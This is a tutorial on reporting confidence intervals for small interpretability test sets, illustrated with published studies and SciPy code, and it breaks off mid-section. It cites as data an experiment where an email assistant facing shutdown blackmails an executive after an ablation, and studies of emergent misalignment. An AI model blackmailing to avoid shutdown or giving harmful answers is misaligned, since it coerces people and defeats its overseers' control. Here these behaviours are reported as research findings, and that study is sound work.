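# Reporting statistical uncertainty in small-sample interpretability results

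## Small curated test sets and the rates drawn from them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal activity as well as its inputs and outputs. Much current work studies large language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. At every token, the model has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and writes to. Researchers look for directions in that vector space that correspond to a concept, or for components that do a particular job, and then check the idea on a set of test prompts.

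Interpretability test sets often contain only a few dozen hand-picked prompts, and the result tends to be quoted as a single number, such as a 70% success rate for an intervention. That number is an estimate, and with so few prompts it can be far from the true rate even if nobody made a mistake.

### From internal activity to a rate

In an ablation, the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or removes from the residual stream whatever lies along a chosen direction, and lets the model finish its computation. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the residual stream, $v$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. In activation patching, the researcher overwrites part of the activity in one run with activity from elsewhere, typically from a run on a second prompt that differs in a single fact. The "clean" prompt and its altered ("corrupted")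 partner together make one test item. Probing does not change the computation. The researcher fits a simple function, often just one direction, to activity from examples with and without some property, then uses it to score new activity. A high score means the information is present but not that the model uses it, so many studies pair a probe with one of the interventions.

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used all four on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Their main tool assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. One of their patches swaps two of these directions. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify *spider*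 without writing the word. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

That item can be scored by whether the top answer became 6, which gives a success rate over many items, or by how far the model's output moved toward 6, which gives an average. The second measure is called the effect. In an arithmetic experiment, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect by taking the logit (the raw score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities) of the answer that the patch implied and subtracting the logit of the true answer. The other techniques offer the same choice. After an ablation, one can record whether the model still shows the behavior being studied, or how much its whole output distribution shifted. A probe's result can be recorded as present or absent, or as a score. For example, past-tense sentences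 moved one of the paper's tense probes by six standard deviations.

A yes-or-no outcome often comes from applying a cut-off to a number, and researchers choose that cut-off. In the spider-type experiments, a swap counted as a success only if the model ranked the new answer first. In another experiment, where the model named an item it had been "thinking of", the item only had to rank in the top five. Researchers also choose the strength of the intervention. In a third experiment, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 of 192 when the researchers doubled its strength. None of these choices is wrong, but a success rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as a success and how strong the intervention was.

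### Why the sets stay small

Each new item like the spider prompt has to meet several requirements. The question must depend on an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the method above, that concept must also be a single token, and it needs a partner from the same category whose answer is different and known. The researcher then has to check that the intermediate concept appears inside the model before swapping it. Filtering can also reduce the number of items. For a test of how a model avoids naming a concept, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 63 items on which the unmodified model named the concept with probability at least 0.85 when asked to name it and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it.

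Probes also take work to prepare, since each concept needs a dataset built for it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, makes this point.

Expert labels are expensive too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the problem for benchmarks, which test a model's answers rather than its internals. One dataset of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million. A benchmark of research-level mathematics has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. They put specialised benchmarks at tens to hundreds of examples per task. There is no obvious reason why interpretability test sets would be larger when their labels also need an expert. Some of these labels are harder to get, because a person has to work out, transcript by transcript, what the model was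 representing at a given moment. When Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an automated auditor could use their tool, the test consisted of 18 claims about six transcripts.

Writing test prompts is often a bigger obstacle than computing time. Running one prompt thirty times is easier than writing thirty different prompts, so studies tend to have many more runs than items.

### Counts behind published figures

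The Claude study is large and carefully documented, and it usually states how many items were used, so it is a fair place to examine what a percentage is based on.

| Measurement | What the authors tested | Result | Interval mentioned in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping an unspoken intermediate | 50 prompts, three models | 54%, 70%, 70% | None for these rates |
| Swapping only part of the intermediate's representation | 90 prompts | 61% for the part the theory singles out, 28% for the rest | 95% Wilson interval |
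| Swapping one word across 16 question templates | 192 swaps | 76 successes (40%) | None |
| Blackmail attempts after an ablation | 180 runs from 6 prompts | 13 attempts (7%) | None; per-prompt rates shown |
| Swapping the language of a passage | 8 passages | Near-total effect on some tasks, almost none on others | None |
| Swapping a character count | 11 passages | The same kind of split between tasks | None |

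The Wilson interval in the second row is a method for success rates that works well when there are few items. Gurnee and colleagues use it on a later chart based on the 50-prompt benchmark, so they could have computed intervals for the headline figures of 54% and 70%, which lack them where most readers will see the figures.

Small differences in percentages are easier to judge as prompt counts. If each prompt counted once, 54% of 50 is 27 prompts and 70% is 35, so Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, trailed the other two by eight prompts. In the 90-prompt experiment, the authors rightly describe the 61% as matching the 60% from an earlier form of the swap, because 55 of 90 is 61% and 54 of 90 is 60%, a difference of one prompt.

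The authors tested 192 swaps, 48 in each of four categories of word (countries, months, animals and numbers). The overall success rate of 40% is correct, but it doesn't represent the results for countries, where 42 of the 48 swaps succeeded, or for numbers, where none did.

The researchers tested for blackmail with a scenario in which an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is also having an affair. The unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as *fake* and *fictional*, it did so in 13. The 180 runs came from six prompts run thirty times each, so the sample size for drawing conclusions about such scenarios in general is six.

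None of this invalidates the paper's central claim, which draws on dozens of experiments of different kinds. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer, though some details differed. On some Qwen prompts, patching the final answer worked about as well as patching the intermediate, whereas in the original study the two interventions took effect at different depths. Such a replication is good evidence that an effect exists but much weaker evidence of its size, so the individual rates deserve more caution than the overall claim.

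### Population, sample and standard error

The target population is the set of prompts that researchers want to make a claim about. The sample is the set they tested. The success rate in the sample is an estimate of the success rate in the population, and a different sample would have given a different estimate.

If an intervention works on exactly 60% of the prompts in a large population, and many teams each test it on ten prompts drawn at random, only about a quarter of the teams will report a 60% success rate. About a third will report a rate of at most 40% or at least 80%. These differences are due to sampling variation, since every team tested the same model competently.

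With ten items, each outcome changes the rate by ten percentage points. If another grader marked one ambiguous answer differently, a rate of 60% would become 50% or 70%. Each outcome changes the rate by 12.5 points with the eight passages in the table above, and by two points with 50 prompts.

The standard error puts a number on this spread. It is the standard deviation that the estimate would show if one could repeat the study many times with fresh samples of the same size. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent items it is approximately

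$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and for an average effect it is the standard deviation of the individual effects divided by $\sqrt{n}$. At a rate of 60%, the standard error is about 15 points with ten items, 7 points with 50, and 1.5 points with a thousand. Because of the square root, halving it takes four times as many items, which is a discouraging exchange for someone who writes them by hand.

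A confidence interval expresses an estimate and its uncertainty as a range. The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure used to compute it. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the population value. Any particular interval either contains that value or doesn't, and the researcher cannot tell which.

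Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and it may be lower than the stated confidence level. Measuring it requires knowing the true value, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real study. Bowyer and colleagues chose a hundred true success rates, generated 200 artificial datasets for each at four sizes between 3 and 100 items, computed intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate. At these sizes, the textbook interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contained the true rate less often than the stated 95%.

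All of these quantities assume that the sample resembles a random draw from the population, but hand-picked prompts are not randomly drawn from any population. The 50 prompts behind the 70% figure all have single-token intermediates, because the method needs them. On a second set of prompts, with intermediates of one to four tokens, Gurnee and colleagues found that the same method's success dropped significantly for the longer concepts. An interval around 70% could not have shown this, because it describes only the uncertainty about prompts like those in the sample. The researcher still has to specify which prompts count as similar.

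The wording of an instruction can also affect the result. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to silently count the characters in a line, the precision of its count, as read from the model's internal activity, ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the researchers phrased the instruction. A study that used only one phrasing could have reported either figure in good faith.

### An invented study of 24 prompts

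In a hypothetical but typical study, a team believes that a certain direction in a model's residual stream produces a behaviour that a reader can mark as present or absent, such as refusing a request. The team writes 24 prompts on which the unmodified model shows the behaviour. The prompts come in four families of six, with one template per family. The team ablates the direction, runs each prompt once and records a success if the behaviour disappears.

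| Family | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| B | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| C | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| D | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| All prompts | 14 of 24 | 58% |

As a control, the team ablates a random direction on the same 24 prompts, and the behaviour disappears on 6 of them (25%). The paper's abstract reads, "ablating the direction removes the behaviour in 58% of cases."

A reader of that sentence cannot tell that each prompt accounts for about four percentage points, or that the standard error is about 10 points even if the 24 prompts are independent. They probably aren't, because six prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together. To the extent that they do, the study contains less information than 24 independent prompts would.

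The overall rate of 58% also doesn't describe any of the individual families. The ablation worked on 11 of the 12 prompts in A and B and on 3 of the 12 in C and D. The direction may matter for one kind of prompt and have little to do with the other, or chance may have exaggerated a smaller difference. Six prompts per family may not be enough to tell which. It would also be useful to know how much the overall rate depends on family A alone.

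If removing a random direction as a control also makes the behaviour disappear on a quarter of the prompts, some of the 14 successes may reflect general damage to the model, and the difference left to explain is eight prompts. The control tested only one random direction, and another might have succeeded on three prompts or on nine.

The abstract also omits how the team chose the direction and the layer. The team may have fixed both before writing the prompts, or it may have tried thirty layers on these same 24 prompts and reported the best, in which case the 58% is partly due to chance. It is also unclear whether "cases" means refusals in general, refusals to English-language requests, or refusals to requests built on these four templates.

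## What counts as one observation

Before anyone computes an interval for the invented study, the team has to decide what "cases" means in its abstract, because each possible claim has its own n. The same 14 successes could support any of these statements:

- An existence claim: there is at least one prompt on which ablating the direction removes the behaviour.
- A rate in this set: on these 24 prompts, ablation removes the behaviour 58% of the time.
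- A rate in a target population: ablation removes the behaviour on 58% of prompts of some wider kind, such as all English-language requests that the model refuses.

An existence claim needs only one item, which the researcher may choose in any way. It also needs evidence that the result on that item was not due to chance, which repeated runs can provide. In the blackmail experiment described above, the model attempted blackmail 13 times after the ablation and not at all before it. This leaves little doubt that the ablation can produce blackmail in that scenario, even with only six prompts.

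If the goal is to estimate the rate on these 24 prompts alone, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. If the model's output is deterministic, 14 of 24 is the exact rate and needs no interval. If the model samples its answers at random, some uncertainty remains, but the researcher can reduce it as far as the available compute allows by running each prompt more times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public, where nobody needs to generalise beyond those questions.

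The previous section's standard error applies to a claim about the rate in a target population. For this claim, n is the number of independent items, which the researcher must draw at random from that population. Usually no list of every prompt in the population exists, and the nearest substitute is a written rule for producing prompts that the team fixes before it sees any results.

In *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the two rates "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" and computes a different interval for each. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most sentences like the one in the invented abstract read as claims about a population, regardless of what the team meant.

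### Candidate units

An interpretability study produces many things that one could count.

| Unit | Claim for which it is the right n |
|---|---|
| Prompts | How the model behaves across inputs of some kind |
| Repeated generations | How often the model does something on one particular prompt |
| Token positions | How activity varies within one particular text |
| Features (directions that a researcher extracts from a model and labels) | What share of this model's features has some property, given a random draw of features |
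| Layers | Where in this model something happens |
| Training seeds (the same training repeated from different random starting points) | What a training procedure tends to produce |
| Models | What language models in general do |

Token positions are the easiest way to get a huge n by accident. Eight passages of 200 tokens give 1,600 vectors of activity, but neighbouring tokens share a subject, an author and most of their context, so a claim about passages still has n = 8. Layers have a similar problem. Each one reads what the earlier ones wrote to the residual stream, so a probe that works at layer 20 will probably work at layer 21, and the second success is hardly a replication. (Trying many layers and reporting the best one is a separate error, which a later section covers.)

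Treating repeated generations as independent observations causes the most trouble in practice. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology research, lists this mistake among its threats to validity. It gives the example of a researcher who samples 1,000 completions from one model and analyses them as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

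The opposite mistake is to run a prompt once and treat the answer as what the model does on that prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in experimental psychology, where researchers forget that they could have drawn other stimuli or samples. With only one sample per prompt, an apparent difference between two prompts may be due entirely to sampling variation.

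*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice or insecure code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In the main experiment, 27.7% of 2,100 answers were misaligned. The answers came from 83 prompts, and Nadaf takes the prompt as the unit and reports an interval of 21% to 35%. Treating all 2,100 answers as independent would narrow it to about 26% to 30%. The answers also came from only three training seeds of one model, so n is three for a claim about what this fine-tuning procedure tends to produce and one for a claim about language models.

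### Why more runs cannot replace prompts

Suppose a researcher runs each of $n$ prompts $K$ times and averages all the results. The average can be off because another set of prompts would have been easier or harder, and also because the model answers the same prompt differently from run to run. Give each prompt its own long-run average. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of those averages between prompts, and $\sigma_w^2$ the typical variance of single runs within a prompt. Averaging $K$ runs divides the within-prompt part by $K$, and averaging over $n$ independent prompts then divides both parts by $n$:

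$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out this decomposition for benchmarks, treating the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. The number of runs appears only in the within-prompt term, so once that term is small, extra runs barely reduce the uncertainty.

For example, suppose an experiment measures a yes-or-no outcome on 10 prompts with 50 runs each. If the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Miller assumes in one example, then the variance between prompts is $\sigma_b^2 = 1/12$ and the average variance within a prompt is $\sigma_w^2 = 1/6$.

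| Design | Between-prompt term | Within-prompt term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 1 run each | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 15.8 points |
| 10 prompts, 50 runs each | 0.0083 | 0.0003 | 9.3 points |
| 10 prompts, unlimited runs | 0.0083 | 0 | 9.1 points |
| 50 prompts, 10 runs each | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 4.5 points |
| 500 prompts, 1 run each | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 2.2 points |

The extra 490 runs reduced the standard error from 15.8 points to 9.3. A million more runs on the same ten prompts would reduce it only to 9.1, whereas spreading the original 500 runs over 50 prompts would halve the 9.3-point error. For estimating the population rate, 500 runs on ten prompts give about the same precision as one run on each of 29 prompts.

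Entering n = 500 into the textbook formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points. That is correct for 500 different prompts, but it is less than a quarter of the true figure if the 500 answers come from only ten prompts. Miller warns against this kind of pooling because several answers to one question are not independent draws.

This mistake can appear in published formulas. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a paper about training models to reason, gives the variance of a score as approximately $p(1-p)/(Qk)$, where $Q$ is the number of problems and $k$ the number of runs on each. The formula treats another run on the same problem as equivalent to a run on a new problem. For a score of 50% on the paper's 30 competition problems, with 128 runs on each, it gives a standard error of 0.8 points. That is fine for those 30 problems, though slightly too large because it includes some of the variation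 between problems. But if difficulty is spread evenly, as above, the standard error when generalizing to similar problems is 5.3 points.

The size of the between-prompt term depends on what the researcher measures. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching with 1,000 tasks and three runs per task, attributes 85 to 92% of the variance to differences between tasks. Wang, however, compares two models on the same questions and finds that run-to-run noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions and the difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores.

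Wang's result is relevant to interpretability because an ablation experiment also compares two versions of a model on the same prompts. If the ablation has about the same effect on every prompt, $\sigma_b^2$ for that effect is small and extra runs are worth doing. If it works on one kind of prompt and fails on another, as it seems to in the invented study, only more prompts will help. A pilot with several runs on each prompt gives an estimate of both terms.

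Many measurements on model internals, such as a logit difference from a single pass through the model, come out the same every time apart from tiny numerical differences, so the number of prompts is the only n. Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes written answers repeatable too, but it doesn't make the prompts more alike. In Miller's evenly spread example, it makes them differ more, because every prompt then always succeeds or always fails. This raises $\sigma_b^2$ from 1/12 to 1/4 and brings the standard error for ten prompts back up to 15.8 points.

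### A case: ten propositions and 250 responses

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces where language models' statements about their own consciousness come from. One part of the study presents ten propositions, such as "I am conscious" and "I have feelings", to OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter model whose developers published its intermediate training stages. Each proposition appears in five frames, including a plain question, one that first tells the model it has no inner life, and one that asks what generated a quoted sentence.

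Šekrst reports that the finished model denied the proposition in 58.8% of responses under the plain frame, with a 95% Wilson interval of 52.6% to 64.7%. That interval uses n = 250, which comes from ten propositions with 25 samples each, according to the methods section.

The interval is sound for how often this model denies these ten propositions in this wording at this sampling temperature. It is too narrow for propositions about inner life in general. At the extreme, if the model answered each proposition the same way every time, the 250 responses would amount to ten observations, and a Wilson interval at n = 10 would run from about 30% to 82%. The right width for the general claim lies between the widths of these two intervals and depends on how much the propositions differ. "Propositions about inner life" is also a loose description, because two of the ten are controls and one of those,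 "I am made of parameters", is not about inner life.

Another part of the study shows even more clearly that such an interval doesn't account for changes in wording. When Šekrst asked the finished model "Are you conscious?" 25 times, the model denied it 23 times, giving an interval of 75% to 98% for the denial rate. With an added instruction to answer in one word without hedging, the denials fell to 15 of 25, or 60%, well outside the interval. The interval was calculated correctly, but the 25 samples measured the model's behaviour on one exact wording, and the second wording was a new item.

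Šekrst anticipates the objection that the samples are not independent, and answers it with counts by proposition. Denial was more frequent when the prompt had already told the model that it had no inner life than under the quotation frame, for all ten propositions at every training stage. The correct n here is ten, the number of propositions. If the frame made no difference and each proposition were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go the same way by chance in about one study in 500. So the evidence that framing matters is good even on the strictest count. The size of the difference is much less certain, and the intervals computed from 250 responses understate that uncertainty.

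Ten items is still very few. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The exact cut-off is a judgement call, only loosely informed by simulations. The package counts items and treats runs as nested within them, so Šekrst's ten propositions would fall below the cut-off with 25 samples each, and more samples per proposition would not change that.

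### What belongs in the denominator

The n in k/n also depends on which items the researcher excluded. Some exclusions are unavoidable, since swapping a model's internal representation of *spider* for *ant* tests nothing if the model doesn't know that a spider has eight legs. But dropping items on which the model fails the base task narrows the population to prompts the model already handles, and the write-up should say so. If the invented team wrote 31 prompts and the unmodified model showed the behaviour on 24, the accurate statement is "14 of the 24 prompts that showed the behaviour, out of 31 written".

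This kind of filter can mislead when the model's answers are random. A prompt that the model refuses eight times in ten will usually pass a filter based on a single run. Even if the ablation does nothing, the refusal will disappear on the next run one time in five, and the team will record a success. An easy remedy is to rerun the unmodified model on the items that pass the filter and use those fresh runs as the baseline.

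Exclusions based on the output are riskier, because the intervention can change which answers are excluded. Nadaf added a direction to an unmodified model at increasing strength and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. At the highest strength in the planned range, 45% of all answers were misaligned. At the next strength above that range, the model mostly produced gibberish and the rate fell to about 5%, which could be mistaken for recovery. Among the few answers that were still coherent, 87% were misaligned. Nadaf reports both rates. Both denominators are valid, but a reader who saw only one of the rates would be misled.

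The same choice comes up in Šekrst's data. Of the 250 responses under the plain frame, 74 matched none of the patterns for denial, assertion, hedging or deflection. Šekrst keeps them in the denominator, so denials are 147 of 250, or 59%. Leaving them out would give 147 of 176, or 84%.

Even a sensible exclusion can change a comparison. In one of Nadaf's experiments, two versions of the model had misalignment rates of 33.7% and 33.3%. Excluding answers on the same subject as the training data, which Nadaf does not count as evidence of broad misalignment, lowered the rates to 22.6% and 20.9% and widened the gap from 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Nadaf applied this rule before comparing any versions. If Nadaf had chosen it after seeing the gap, readers could not tell whether the exclusion was principled or just convenient.

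The worst case is keeping prompts because they worked. Suppose the invented team wrote 40 prompts, saw the ablation succeed on 14, and discarded 16 of the failures as badly worded. The team would again report 14 of 24, although the true count was 14 of 40, or 35%. An interval formula uses only the successes and the total, so it gives the same interval as if the team had written only 24 prompts. Adding more prompts selected the same way makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

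Even well-meant selection of questions can have a large effect. Nadaf recounts that Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The eight questions are good evidence that the phenomenon exists, but they give a rate about three times that of the larger set, and taking more samples per question would not have revealed the discrepancy. Software won't detect it either. Arawjo's package, for example, starts from a finished spreadsheet of results and leaves the creation of the test set to other work.

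### Findings that need no statistics

Some interpretability researchers would object to starting with counts. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, argue that a young field should treat qualitative results as first-class evidence. A summary statistic reduces rich data to one number and hides most of what is going on. Worse, a researcher can measure a metric rigorously even if nobody has shown that it tracks the property of interest. In their own work, summary statistics made a change to their feature-finding method look promising until they inspected the features by eye.

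They propose replacing significance tests with the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither noise nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope, which would be just as convincing if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first and never mentioned them. On this view, selection doesn't matter when the pattern is far beyond anything chance could produce.

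The argument is right for existence claims. If a pattern of a given clarity appears by chance in one feature out of 20, a researcher who looks through 200 features will find about ten such patterns. If the pattern is as unlikely to appear by chance as Hooke's cells, say one in a million, looking through 200 features will almost never produce an accidental match.

Many interpretability findings can't be established by a single example. The spider-to-ant swap produced the answer that the theory predicted, but animals have only a handful of plausible leg counts, so a single hit could be luck. The existence claim is convincing because similar swaps produced the specific predicted answer on dozens of different questions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformer models, raises this objection to one-line claims such as "this head is an induction head" (a component that continues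 repeated sequences). A sceptic can't tell from any one such claim whether the researcher has found the mechanism or fitted a story to noise. The paper's remedy is to set numerical thresholds before the analysis. This stops a researcher from quietly weakening a failed claim, but the number may still not measure the right thing, which is Olah and Jermyn's worry.

Olah and Jermyn also warn that structure in a result may come from something other than what is being studied. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, can look impressively structured mostly because the original image was. Similarly, a fluent, cunning blackmail email after an ablation looks striking, but the model could write fluent emails without the ablation. The evidence about the ablated directions comes from comparing the ablated runs with the unmodified ones.

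The argument does not extend to claims about rates. Hooke's drawing showed that cork contains cells, but nobody could have used it to work out what share of materials contain them. The essay itself says that white blood cells were first counted decades after cells were discovered. A paper that shows one striking example and then says the model "typically" or "often" behaves this way is making a claim about a rate in a population, not only about existence, so it needs to report the items, how they were sampled, and an interval for the rate.

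## Confidence intervals for a success rate

Once a team has decided what to count as n, it can compute an interval for k/n with one line of code, but the best-known formula works badly at the sample sizes common in interpretability. All the formulas below assume n independent items, each drawn at random from the target population. Items that come in families need a wider interval, which a later section covers.

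### The Wald interval and its failures

If a share $p$ of the population would succeed, the number of successes $k$ among $n$ random items follows a binomial distribution. The observed rate $\hat p = k/n$ then has the standard error given earlier, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. By the central limit theorem, $\hat p$ roughly follows a normal distribution around $p$ when $n$ is large, so in about 95% of samples

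$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The researcher doesn't know $p$ and so cannot compute the right-hand side. The Wald interval gets round this by using the observed rate there instead:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For 7 successes in 10 this gives 70% plus or minus 28 points, or 42% to 98%.

The substitution works poorly when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1. If all ten items succeed, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though ten successes can't prove that the intervention never fails. None of the 48 number swaps in the Claude study described earlier succeeded, so the Wald interval for that result is 0% to 0%.

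The interval can also include impossible values. For example, nine successes in ten give an interval of 71% to 109%. This happens whenever the rarer outcome occurs at least once but makes up less than $z^2/(n+z^2)$ of the $n$ items, where $z$ is 1.96. With 24 prompts, that means 1 to 3 successes or 21 to 23. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results, on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and on a mathematics competition with 15.

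Cutting the interval off at 100% makes it look better but doesn't improve its coverage. Suppose the true rate is 90% and many teams test ten items each. About 35% of them will see ten successes and report a zero-width interval at 100%, which misses the true rate. The few teams that see five or fewer successes will also report intervals that miss it, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time.

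The Wald interval is more reliable for rates near 50%, though the improvement is smaller than one might expect. At a true rate of 50%, its coverage is 95.1% with 17 items and 90.4% with 18, because the extra item changes which success counts are possible and therefore which intervals include 50%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call this behaviour chaotic and warn against trusting the usual textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe. One such rule requires at least five expected successes and five expected failures, which the 18-item case meets with nine of each.

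### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval starts from the same inequality but keeps the unknown $p$ in the standard error. It contains every candidate value of $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that candidate. Statisticians call this comparison the score test.

To find its ends, square both sides and collect the terms in $p$:

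$$(n+z^2)\,p^2 - (2n\hat p + z^2)\,p + n\hat p^2 \le 0.$$

This is a quadratic in $p$, and its two roots are the limits of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 7 successes in 10 trials, the Wilson interval is 40% to 89%, and the Wald interval is 42% to 98%. They differ mainly at the upper end. If the true rate were 98.4%, the Wald upper limit, a team would see seven or fewer successes in ten trials only about once in 2,000 studies, so a 95% interval should exclude that rate. The Wald interval includes it because it uses the standard error for a rate of 70%, which is more than three times the standard error for a rate of 98.4%.

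The centre of the Wilson interval is $(k + z^2/2)/(n + z^2)$, which is the success rate after adding about four imaginary items, half of them successes. For 14 of 24 the centre is 57% rather than 58%, and for 10 of 10 it is 86%. The rate to report is still k/n. Because the interval is not symmetric around that rate, it is better written as a range than as "plus or minus".

When every item succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$. Ten successes in ten trials give an interval of 72% to 100%, and three in three give 44% to 100%. Reporting the interval is more useful than reporting only the 100% success rate.

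In the invented study, 14 successes on 24 prompts give a Wilson interval of 39% to 76%. The interval extends below 50%, so the data are compatible with an ablation that fails on most prompts of this kind. In the Claude study, the success rates of 70% and 54% on 50 prompts have Wilson intervals of 56% to 81% and 40% to 67% if each prompt counts once. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the models differ, because both answered the same prompts and a paired comparison can be more precise.

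Agresti and Coull proposed adding two successes and two failures before using the Wald formula, which is easy to do by hand. For 14 successes in 24 trials, this gives an interval of 39% to 75%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The interval can still extend below 0% or above 100%. For example, ten successes in ten trials become 12 of 14, which gives 67% to 104%.

### The exact interval

The Wilson interval avoids Wald's substitution but still relies on the normal approximation. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the true rate at which $k$ or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would have that probability. For ten successes in ten, the lower limit solves $p^{10} = 0.025$, which gives 69%.

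Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because of how they calculate it, although its coverage is usually above 95%. Success counts are whole numbers, so the probability in each tail is rarely exactly 2.5%, and the method always errs towards a wider interval. In the earlier example, with ten items and a true rate of 90%, it contains the true rate 98.7% of the time, compared with 93% for the Wilson interval. The extra width guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate and sample size, which no other method here does.

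### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, so the researcher can say that, given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't justify.

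A uniform prior treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the posterior under this prior is a Beta distribution (a standard family on the range 0 to 1) with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. The Jeffreys prior gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1, and leads to parameters $k+\tfrac12$ and $n-k+\tfrac12$. With either prior, the 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of the posterior.

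The exact interval has a similar form. Its lower limit is the 2.5% point of a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$, and its upper limit is the 97.5% point of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. The Jeffreys parameters are halfway between these two pairs, which helps explain why the Jeffreys interval is a little narrower.

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, calculates all four:

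```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

k, n = 14, 24
result = binomtest(k, n)
wilson   = result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
exact    = result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="exact")
jeffreys = beta(k + 0.5, n - k + 0.5).interval(0.95)
uniform  = beta(k + 1, n - k + 1).interval(0.95)
```

If the call to `proportion_ci` names no method, SciPy returns the exact interval.

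| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/10 | 42–98% | 40–89% | 35–93% | 39–91% | 39–89% |
| 10/10 | 100–100% | 72–100% | 69–100% | 78–100% | 72–100% |
| 0/20 | 0–0% | 0–16% | 0–17% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 14/24 | 39–78% | 39–76% | 37–78% | 39–76% | 39–76% |

The choice of formula makes little difference in the invented study. All five intervals are at least 37 percentage points wide, and any two differ by at most about two points at either end. The choice matters most when nearly all the items succeed or nearly all fail.

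For 10 of 10, the uniform-prior interval stops at 99.8%, a detail lost to rounding in the table. The interval therefore excludes the possibility that the intervention always works, which is awkward if the mechanism may be deterministic. With the Jeffreys interval, the usual convention is to set the lower limit to 0 when $k=0$ and the upper limit to 1 when $k=n$.

### When nothing happens in n trials

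Interpretability papers often report that something never happened, for example that a control ablation never changed the answer. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no cases in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

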